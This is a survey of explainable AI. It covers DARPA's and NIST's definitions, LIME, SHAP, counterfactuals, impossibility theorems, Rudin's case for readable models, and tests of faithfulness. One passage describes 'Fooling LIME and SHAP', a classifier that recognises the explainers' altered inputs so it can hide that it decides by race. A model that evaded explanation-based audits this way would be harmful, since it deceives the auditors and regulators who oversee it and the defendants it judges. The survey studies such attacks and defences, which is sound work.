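# Explainable AI: whether systems can give their reasons, describe their weaknesses and show how they will behave

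## The three requirements and where they come from

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The need for it comes mostly from machine learning. When a programmer writes every step of a program, someone can trace an odd output back to the step that caused it. A system that learns from data stores what it has learned as numbers, millions or billions of them in a large neural network. People cannot follow how such a system works by reading these numbers, which makes it an opaque model. Banks, hospitals, courts and armies all have uses for opaque models, and people in each of them eventually ask why the system produced a particular output.

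In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha set out the definition used by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Department of Defense. Under this definition, an explainable system can give a human user its rationale (the reasons for a particular output or action), describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future.

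DARPA issued its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021, according to XAITK, the programme's software toolkit. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. The teams worked on two kinds of task, which were picking out events of interest in video and other data and controlling simulated autonomous vehicles.

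DARPA had a particular user in mind, someone who depends on what the system decides, recommends or does. One of its examples is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm, knows that many are false alarms, and has to choose which to pursue. Another is a test operator who must work out on which missions to use a new autonomous vehicle. When Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, briefed prospective bidders the day after the call, he listed six things such a user should know:

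- why the system did what it did
- why it did not do something else
- when it succeeds
- when it fails
- when to trust it
- how to correct an error

The two "why" questions concern the rationale, and the questions about success and failure concern strengths and weaknesses. Knowing when to trust the system requires both, along with some idea of what it will do next. The definition does not cover correcting errors. DARPA treated that as a bonus and warned that it was beyond most machine learning techniques of the time. The agency also ranked explaining single decisions as the most basic capability and explaining the strengths and weaknesses of the whole model as harder.

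The practical aim of all this was for users to "appropriately trust" their systems. DARPA wanted something close to what researchers now call appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A user who instead accepts every recommendation trusts the system completely and gains nothing from an explanation.

### Three claims that can be checked

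As worded, the requirements are hard to test. For example, a system could meet the demand for a rationale by giving any reason at all, even a false one. Each requirement therefore needs to be restated as a claim that could turn out false.

Giving a system's rationale means claiming that the stated reason is the one that produced the output. If a system names a feature of the input as its reason, changing that feature should tend to change the output, and changing features that played no part should not. A description of strengths and weaknesses is a claim that the stated limits match the real errors. A developer who warns that a model is unreliable on blurred photographs is predicting where it will make mistakes, and counting the mistakes can support or refute that prediction.

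The claim about future behaviour is that a person who has learned how the system works can predict what it will do in new cases. This is usually called simulatability. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two ways researchers have measured it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and its output, and predicts how the output would change if the input changed in a given way. The useful measure is how much better these people predict than people who had no explanation, because if a model approves nine applications in ten, anyone can predict it fairly well by always guessing "approved".

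The claim about the rationale is stricter than anything DARPA wrote down. Gunning and Aha held that an explanation should be judged by how it helps its users, so the programme measured its effects on them: their ratings of its clarity and usefulness, the accuracy of their mental model of the system, their performance on a task, and whether they trusted the system appropriately. The mental-model measure included predicting what the system would do, but none of the measures involved directly comparing the explanation with the computation that produced the output.

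The three claims are also independent of one another. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan, and the bank's letter gives her existing debts as the reason. This is true, because the model would have approved her with smaller debts and everything else the same. The bank also assures its staff that the model is equally reliable for all applicants, when it wrongly refuses self-employed people far more often than employees. The woman's brother, who has no debts, reads her letter and expects approval. The model refuses him for his short credit history, which the bank had no reason to mention to her. The bank gave a true reason for one decision, but that reason did not show anyone where the model errs or help the brother predict his own result.

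The bank could instead do well only at describing weaknesses. It tests the model thoroughly and publishes correct error rates for every group of applicants, but it takes the reasons in its letters from a stock list, and no applicant can predict what the model will do. Or the bank could do well only at prediction. In this case the model decides by postcode, and the town's poorer residents live in a few districts. Staff believe that the model refuses people below a certain income, and this rule lets them predict its decisions almost perfectly. The rule gives the wrong reason and no information about errors, but it keeps predicting well until someone with a good salary moves into one of those districts.

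Evidence for one requirement therefore cannot stand in for evidence for another. The case also shows how far the idea now extends beyond DARPA's user, who in a bank would be the loan officer. The officer can overrule the model, but the applicant can only contest the result or change her circumstances, so she may need a different explanation. A regulator or an engineer looking for faults would need yet another.

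### Faithful and plausible, local and global, post hoc and built in

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The letter about debts was both, while the income rule was only plausible. Users cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they respond to its plausibility. Human explanations are not a safe benchmark either. Phillips and colleagues reviewed the psychological literature and concluded that the explanations people give for their own judgements are largely unreliable.

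Faithfulness is also separate from whether the decision was right. If a model refuses a loan applicant who would have repaid, a faithful explanation accurately describes the bad reason for the refusal, which is one of the more useful things an explanation can do. A model can also reach the right answer while its explanation describes a process it didn't use.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision or a small group of them, and a global explanation covers the whole model. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, allows both. The list of weights is a global explanation. Multiplying the weights by one applicant's figures gives a local explanation, because it shows what counted for and against her. The rationale DARPA demands is a local explanation. Its other two demands concern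 the model as a whole, and the brother's refusal shows how little a single local explanation may reveal about that.

The remaining distinction is where the explanation comes from. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to be its own explanation, such as a small decision tree, a short list of rules or a regression with few inputs. The reader sees the model's actual computation, so the explanation is faithful, although the model may still be wrong about the world. A post hoc explanation is produced after the output, by a method separate from the model's own computation. Many such methods need no access to the model's internals and instead send it inputs and record the outputs. Some produce feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for the output. Others produce counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the result,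 for instance that the model would have approved the loan if the debts had been £5,000 lower. A counterfactual can be true and still reveal little about how the model works, which suits a company that wants to keep its model secret.

### NIST's four principles

DARPA's is not the only official list. Phillips and colleagues proposed four principles in their report, which NIST numbers IR 8312, for any system that someone intends or requires to be explainable:

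- **Explanation**: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes. This sets no standard of quality.
- **Meaningful**: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- **Explanation accuracy**: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the process behind it.
- **Knowledge limits**: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

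NIST requires explanation accuracy, which DARPA's definition lacks. An explanation must faithfully reflect the system's processing, and NIST treats this separately from whether anyone understands it. The two goals can conflict. A weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" is clear to almost everyone but leaves out why forecasters issued it, while a full account of a system's processing may be accurate but useless to most readers. NIST allows the balance to vary with the audience and purpose.

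NIST's knowledge limits principle resembles DARPA's demand about strengths and weaknesses, but it concerns when a system should decline a particular query. NIST's example is a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, it should reply that it can find no bird, and given a blurred picture of a bird, it should reply that the image is too poor to name the species. DARPA wanted users to know in advance when the system as a whole succeeds and when it fails. A system might decline individual queries sensibly even though nobody has documented where its confident answers go wrong. In 2021 NIST knew of only limited work on measuring knowledge limits, and it left their evaluation out of its survey.

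None of the principles on NIST's list requires that users be able to predict what the system will do. The report includes simulatability, but as one way to measure whether an explanation is meaningful.

### From printed rules to unlabelled numbers

AI systems were easier to explain when they consisted of rules that people had written. The standard example is MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. Each of its rules gave a conclusion to draw if certain findings held. When the program asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. Each further WHY moved one step up the chain of reasoning, until the doctor reached the overall goal of the consultation. The designers wanted people to accept the program, and Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in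 *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and laypeople would more readily accept one that could explain its actions.

These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules the program was using, but users still found them inadequate. One MYCIN rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. A doctor who asked for the reasoning would see the rule, but not the medical reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bone and discolours the teeth. Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, later used this rule as an example of one that is hard to understand. His paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* sorted what the rules left out into three kinds of knowledge: how the rules and their concepts fit together, the strategy that determines the order in which the program pursues them, and the support that justifies each rule. The gap became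 obvious when the researchers reused MYCIN's explanations to teach students and were surprised by how little the students could learn from them.

Another complaint was that MYCIN gave every user the same explanation. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and recorded how complex and important each item was, so that it could fit an explanation to the person asking. In NIST's terms, MYCIN's explanations were accurate but not meaningful enough. Much of the present worry about AI explanations is instead that they are fluent but may not be accurate.

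Rule-based systems lost ground for other reasons. DARPA described them as too expensive to build and too brittle for the complexities of the real world, and machine learning overtook them. A neural network can also print its steps, in a sense, because every multiplication and addition in it is open to inspection, but the complete printout would explain nothing. Miller (2019) points out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the units between a network's input and its output carry no label that a person can interpret. Experts who understand the algorithm and can implement it themselves often still cannot find the reason for a given decision. MYCIN's steps were readable because people had written them in terms they already used. Training produces a network's steps, and it favours whatever gives good outputs, whether or not people have a word for it.

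Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This text resembles the earlier printed trace, but the network generates it by the same unlabelled arithmetic as everything else it writes, so researchers have to test whether it describes the computation behind the answer.

DARPA issued its call before these models existed. It assumed that the most accurate techniques tend to be the hardest to explain, a trade-off that some researchers dispute, and proposed three strategies to give developers a range of options. The first, deep explanation, changes a neural network's design or training so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a way to generate explanations. The second, interpretable models, uses techniques that learn a readable structure from the start, such as a list of rules or a map of causes and effects.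 The third, model induction, treats a finished model as a black box, feeds it inputs, and uses the outputs to infer a simpler model that approximates it.

Only the interpretable models are guaranteed to give faithful explanations. For deep explanation, DARPA suggested training a second network to write explanations without identifying what the features inside the original network mean, much as a captioning program describes a photograph. For model induction, it even suggested that "story generation" might be used to "rationalize" a system's reasoning in a plausible way. Even without a generated story, the simpler model only approximates the opaque one. It has matched the original on the inputs someone tested, but the applicant who was refused a loan needs to know whether it also matches on hers.

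## What mathematics shows about explaining an opaque model

One way to help that applicant is to stop approximating the whole model and approximate it only around her case. A model that is too complicated to summarise may still behave simply when its input changes a little, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned this idea into a post hoc method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It treats the model as a black box and takes five steps:

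1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise and that can be present or absent. In a text the parts are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks quickly as the copy gets further from the original.
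5. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using no more parts than a person can take in.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the opaque model, π weights the copies by closeness, L measures how badly g matches f on those weighted copies, and Ω penalises the complexity of g.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, so someone who had seen only that score would probably have trusted it. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

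They also described two cases where the method fails. A model that labels sepia photographs as "retro" responds to the tint of the whole image, so no list of patches can explain it. If a model's behaviour curves sharply even close to the case being explained, no linear model will fit it well. Anyone can measure the fit on the altered copies, which gives some warning.

### Dividing up the credit

The methods are easier to compare using an invented loan model, which estimates an applicant's risk of default from whether her income is low and whether she has missed a payment. The estimate is 10% for someone with neither problem, 20% with a low income alone, 30% with a missed payment alone and 60% with both. The bank refuses anyone above 25%. An applicant with both problems is 50 percentage points above the 10% baseline, and she wants to know how much of that is due to her income.

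The answer depends on which fact comes first:

| Order of adding the facts | Low income adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 40 points (20% to 60%) |
| Missed payment first | 30 points (30% to 60%) | 20 points (10% to 30%) |
| Average | 20 points | 30 points |

Neither order has a better claim than the other, so a natural solution is to average them. This is the rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to machine learning under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). For a model with M features, the share of feature i is

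φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in v when feature i is added to S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always one half, which gives the averages in the table.

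Lundberg and Lee's main argument for this formula is that no other way of giving each feature a single additive share has all three of these properties. The shares and the baseline add up to the model's actual output, as 10 + 20 + 30 adds up to 60 here. A feature that is absent from the case gets nothing. And if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

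LIME also gives each feature a single additive share, but its usual weights do not produce Shapley values. If LIME gave almost no weight in the loan example to the copy with both problems fixed, the best linear fit would assign 30 points to income and 40 to the missed payment, which are the drops in risk from fixing each problem alone. The same fit would predict a risk of −10% for an applicant with neither problem. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make LIME return Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. Two respectable methods can therefore give different numbers for the same decision, because LIME describes the model close to the applicant and Shapley values compare her with a baseline.

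Real models raise two further difficulties. Most cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's data and averages the results, which makes the shares depend on whose data it uses. The number of feature sets also doubles with every added feature, passing a billion at 30. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that exact computation is NP-hard, or hard in a closely related sense, for a range of neural networks and collections of decision trees. No known method solves such problems in a time that stays manageable as the model grows, and probably none exists. In practice, people usually receive estimates of Shapley values.

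### The smallest change that alters the outcome

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different outcome, as in the earlier example of an applicant who would have got the loan with £5,000 less debt. It does not divide responsibility for the outcome among the inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with the EU's data protection law in mind.

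Finding such an explanation resembles training in reverse. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model until its outputs are right. The search for a counterfactual keeps the model fixed and adjusts the applicant's data until the output is the one she wants. It looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the altered input and the real one, x. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

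The smallest changes that would alter a prediction depend heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they used ordinary squared distance, one student would have needed a grade average of −1.6. They got more sensible results by dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies and adding these up, which also favours changing few features. By this measure, one white student with an exam score of 18.3 would have needed 34.9, and a black student with 28.0 would have needed to score 33.5 and be white.

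This last result is evidence that the network used race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have been evidence that the network ignored it, because a counterfactual describes only one way to get a different outcome, and there are usually several. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people more than one counterfactual, taking into account what those people can change.

In the loan model, removing the missed payment is the only single change that gets the applicant the loan. Without the missed payment, her risk is 20% and the bank approves her. With a higher income but the missed payment still on her record, her risk is 30% and the bank still refuses her. The counterfactual explanation therefore includes only the missed payment, although SHAP attributes 20 of the 50 points to income. Both explanations are correct, but they suggest different reasons for the refusal.

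The shares could mislead her about the missed payment. If she subtracts its 30 points from her 60% risk, she gets 30% and concludes that clearing it would not be enough, when in fact her risk would fall by 40 points. The two problems add more risk together than they would separately, and SHAP splits this extra risk between them. Changing the bank's limit would also change what she needs to fix, but not her Shapley shares. At a limit of 35%, fixing either problem would be enough, while at 15% she would have to fix both.

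An applicant who wants the loan needs the counterfactual, while someone checking whether the model penalises low incomes learns more from the shares.

### What feature attributions cannot reveal

Widely used attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not reliably show how changing a feature would change a model's output. People often take a positive attribution to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and one near zero to mean that the feature does not matter. Liu and colleagues, for example, inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on how patients' survival compared. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences are unsafe for every attribution method that is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients both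 are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

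Suppose a user applies a rule to the attributions to decide whether the model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. The rule has a worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and a worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1 for any rule, and tossing a coin already achieves 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to the feature or ignores it.

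A model with one feature shows why. Suppose it uses only income, and predicts a risk of 30% for one applicant and an average of 20% across all applicants. Completeness fixes the attribution for her income at the difference, 10 points. Whether another £1,000 would raise or lower her predicted risk depends on the slope of the curve at her income. One can tilt the curve either way around that point, keeping her risk at 30%, and then adjust it at very different incomes to bring the average back to 20%. The attribution is 10 points whichever way the curve slopes at her income.

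The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models may be less difficult. It shows that the attribution alone cannot settle the matter, but someone who knows more about the model might still use it well. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in the average case. For a family of very simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve in between a quarter and a half of cases. Their experiments on trained networks were consistent with this.

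Mathematical results also show that some questions about an opaque model can still be answered. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. For tiny changes, the gradient, which is the slope of the output at the applicant's own data, gives the right answer where SHAP may not. For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs. One example tests whether a model reacts to ten pixels where a watermark appears. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch more than 90% of the models that do react, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits narrow questions. Anyone with access to the model can also check a counterfactual explanation by running the altered application.

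Another option is to assign numbers to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features fail even on extremely simple functions if these contain one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. A similar approach would describe the loan model exactly, with 10 points for low income, 20 for the missed payment and 20 more for having both.

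### How much simpler an explanation can be

These results concern particular methods, but some recent papers look for limits that apply to any explanation simpler than the model. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces its outputs, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. He proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output on at least one input. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, its short program would also reproduce the model's outputs, so the model could not be significantly more complex than the explanation.

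The theorem is almost true by definition, and it is weaker than it sounds. The explanation might differ from the model only on one input that never occurs. The theorem also does not apply to a large network that computes something simple, because a short program could reproduce it. An explanation that covers only a region of the inputs can be much simpler without losing accuracy there, as Rao also argues, and LIME relies on this.

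Rao's results on smooth functions give a better idea of the difficulty. One can approximate such a function by dividing the input space into cells and listing one value for each. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 cells and ten inputs need ten billion. The number of cells sets an upper limit on how long the explanation has to be, and many models will need far less. Still, its growth suggests why methods that work on two features may not work on hundreds.

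Explanations are often required to be sufficient, meaning that the model's prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation is removed. According to *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026), no method can always meet this requirement on a task where two inputs with different labels can be reduced to the same smaller input. For example, deleting words from a positive review and a negative one might leave the same sentence. This problem lies in the task, and one can check a dataset for it before choosing a method.

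Even when a simple explanation exists, a post hoc method may not find it. LIME and Kernel SHAP use only the model's scores on copies of the input with parts removed, and each score carries limited information. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats this process as a communication channel with limited capacity. If the explanation requires more detail than the channel can carry, no way of processing the scores will recover it reliably.

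The difficulties remain even when the model is readable. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) considers how to find a set of facts that makes one output sufficiently probable and contains nothing superfluous. Finding such a set is NP-hard even for decision trees, although an efficient method exists for the corresponding explanation of the whole model. A person can easily follow the tree's path to a decision, but the path may include facts that made no difference.

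### Rudin's case for readable models

LIME's explanations are meant to be faithful only near the prediction being explained, because an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that, because of this limitation, decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment call for inherently interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would make that model unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and the people relying on it may not know where. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten.

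As it stands, this argument applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual makes a claim about one applicant, and that claim can be entirely true. One can also run both models on her application to see whether they agree. Rudin's other point, that an approximation can match a model's outputs while using different features, is harder to answer. The staff's income rule did this for the bank that decided by postcode. In data Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple rule based on race might imitate a model that never uses race. A defendant might then be wrongly told that the model predicts his arrest because he is black. Rudin thinks journalists at ProPublica made this kind of mistake when they analysed COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. She suggests calling such approximations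 "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

Her alternative is practical only if readable models are accurate enough. She gives a reason to expect this. Many datasets allow a large number of different models that are about equally accurate, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which it can be proved that a simpler model will do about as well as a complex one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reduces the argument to two conditions. The outcome must be noisy enough that many models do about equally well, and functions from a simple family must be able to come close to those from the complex one. Loan repayment seems to meet the first condition, because borrowers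 fall ill or lose their jobs for reasons that don't appear on the application form, so a model can't predict these events from it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that the link between noise and many good models has been proved only in specific cases, and it describes the link between having many good models and having simple ones as a correlation.

Post hoc explanation is also harder when many good models exist. Suppose income and rent rise together, so that one accurate model relies mostly on income and another mostly on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can at once reflect what each model does, stay the same from model to model, and put every pair of features in order. Allowing ties restores consistency between models. A bank that insists on naming one top reason may therefore give two identical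 applicants different reasons, depending on which of the two models it used.

### The evidence from tables of data

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. This comparison is slightly flawed as evidence about opaque models, because Rudin believes that COMPAS is secret rather than complicated and would be readable if its owner published it. Her second example, a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, doesn't have this problem. FICO told entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. Readable models did as well as black boxes, and one readable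 model won a prize.

Broader comparisons partly support her. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores from 0 to 1 on seven tabular datasets, which hold data in rows and named columns. On five of them, the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree scored within about 0.04 of XGBoost, an opaque method that adds up the outputs of many trees. On the other two, it scored 0.10 and 0.19 lower. A neural network that the paper classes as fully interpretable came within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and 0.06 on the seventh. So some of the apparent loss in performance from using readable models comes from comparing modern opaque methods with old readable ones.

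However, a model described as "interpretable" can still be partly opaque. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts by taking a weighted average over known examples, so a user can see which past cases counted and by how much. Across 55 datasets, its variants came within 0.12 percentage points of the accuracy of an opaque version. But a neural network still determines how similar the cases are. A loan applicant could learn that the model compared her with twelve people who defaulted, but not why the network rated them as similar to her.

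Other evidence on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug research tasks, in which opaque methods were more accurate by a limited margin, and a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce especially compact models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that building a good readable model takes more computation and expertise, but thinks this is worthwhile when a mistake could keep someone in prison.

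### Language, images and the supposed trade-off

Nobody has written a short list of rules that translates a contract or recognises a bird as well as a large neural network. Rudin's argument suggests why. The columns of a table already have meaning, so a simple function of them can be both readable and accurate. A single pixel means almost nothing, and no simple function of pixels comes close to what a network computes. People also agree about what most photographs show, so image data has less of the noise that makes many different models equally good.

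Rudin replies that interpretability should mean something different for images. She describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images and add up the similarities. Such a network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training images. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. The model really does compute its answer from this sum, but it uses a learned measure of similarity that a person cannot interpret.

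A related problem affects models that first score an image for named concepts, such as "striped wing", and then choose a label from the scores. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that exact scores improve accuracy but can also carry information unrelated to the named concept, which makes the explanation unfaithful. It replaces the scores with written captions, but an opaque model writes them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to text, with a design that allows each concept's contribution to the next word to be computed directly. This would explain the last step faithfully, but a large network still determines which concepts are activated.

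Rudin objects that DARPA's chart of an assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability was based on no data and had no units on its axes. She also describes a project on failures in New York's electricity grid in which interpretability improved accuracy. The algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the results let the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by much more. She argues that the trade-off should be measured for each task. She also proposes that any organisation introducing a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

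*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) nevertheless proves a theorem that resembles DARPA's chart. It shows that four conditions cannot all hold: the system's environment is complex, the system performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. This is compatible with Rudin's results if the predictable part of default or rearrest is simple, because the first condition then fails and the other three can hold together. Language is complex, so anyone who wants a capable language model and a readable explanation of it has to give up complete faithfulness. The proof does not cover partly faithful explanations, so researchers have to measure how much faithfulness is lost.

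## Tests of whether a stated reason is the real one

To measure how faithful an explanation is, a tester needs to know at least part of the right answer in advance. Nobody can list everything that happens inside a large network, but anyone with access to it can change one thing, see whether the output changes, and check whether the explanation accounts for the result. For the bank whose model decides by postcode, a tester could resubmit a refused application, changing only the address to one in a richer district. If the model now approves it, the postcode made the difference, and a refusal letter that gives income as the reason is wrong, even if it sounds sensible.

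These tests are better at refuting explanations than confirming them, because an explanation that identifies the cause a tester planted may still miss others that nobody thought to plant.

### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

A saliency map is a feature attribution for pixels, drawn as a picture in which the brightest pixels counted most. Researchers had proposed many ways of computing these maps, and often judged them by how sensible the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so they replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and recomputed the map at each stage. If a map describes what the network learned, it should change completely.

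In a similar test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels. The network did no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces much the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map cannot explain what the second network learned from the true labels.

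The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network and highlights broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. The maps from these two failed methods hardly changed however much of the network was random, and they looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason for answering "bird", which helps explain why people had found such maps convincing.

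After several layers had been scrambled, the Integrated Gradients map still looked like the bird, but the signs of its values had changed. With the signs taken into account, its correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the scrambling began, which someone comparing the two pictures by eye would have missed.

Later work was more favourable to Guided Backpropagation. *Sanity Checks* mostly used images with one main object, where an outline of the object and a map of the evidence are hard to tell apart. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to label each image by only one of them. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that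 randomising the weights changed the output of every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified. Some developers of new methods now run the test on their own work, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

Passing shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. The map could still highlight the wrong pixels, and for natural photographs there is usually no correct map to compare it with.

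### A classifier built to look innocent

Nobody had designed those networks to mislead anyone. A company with something to hide might, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, worked out how. Many of the altered copies that LIME and Kernel SHAP feed to a model combine features in ways that no real person does, so it is easy to train a program to recognise them. Slack and colleagues put such a detector in front of two decision rules:

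- If the input looks like a real person, the classifier decides by race alone.
- If the input looks like an altered copy, the classifier decides by a feature that has nothing to do with race.

They tested this on records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, the Florida county where Rudin found her three rules. On real defendants, the race rule labels every black person high risk and everyone else low risk. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set. The version built to fool SHAP moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants, and its decisions matched the race rule for 91% of them. SHAP was harder to fool partly because its shares must add up to the model's output, which tends to spread the credit over several features.

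The attack depends on the detector being able to tell copies from real people. When Slack and colleagues used one that could not, both methods named race as the most important feature. One defence is therefore to generate more realistic copies. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to foil the attack. The attack works only on someone who relies on the explanations. If a regulator had the classifier's actual decisions, counting high-risk labels by race would expose the rule. The attack shows that an explanation computed from artificial inputs is evidence of how the model treats those inputs, which may differ from how it treats real people.

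### Six methods, one prediction

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods in their work, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

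Krishna and colleagues measured how often explanation methods disagree. They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four datasets, and checked whether each pair of methods chose the same top features, ranked them in the same positions and gave them the same signs. For a neural network trained on the Florida data, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient-based methods, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001 with each other.

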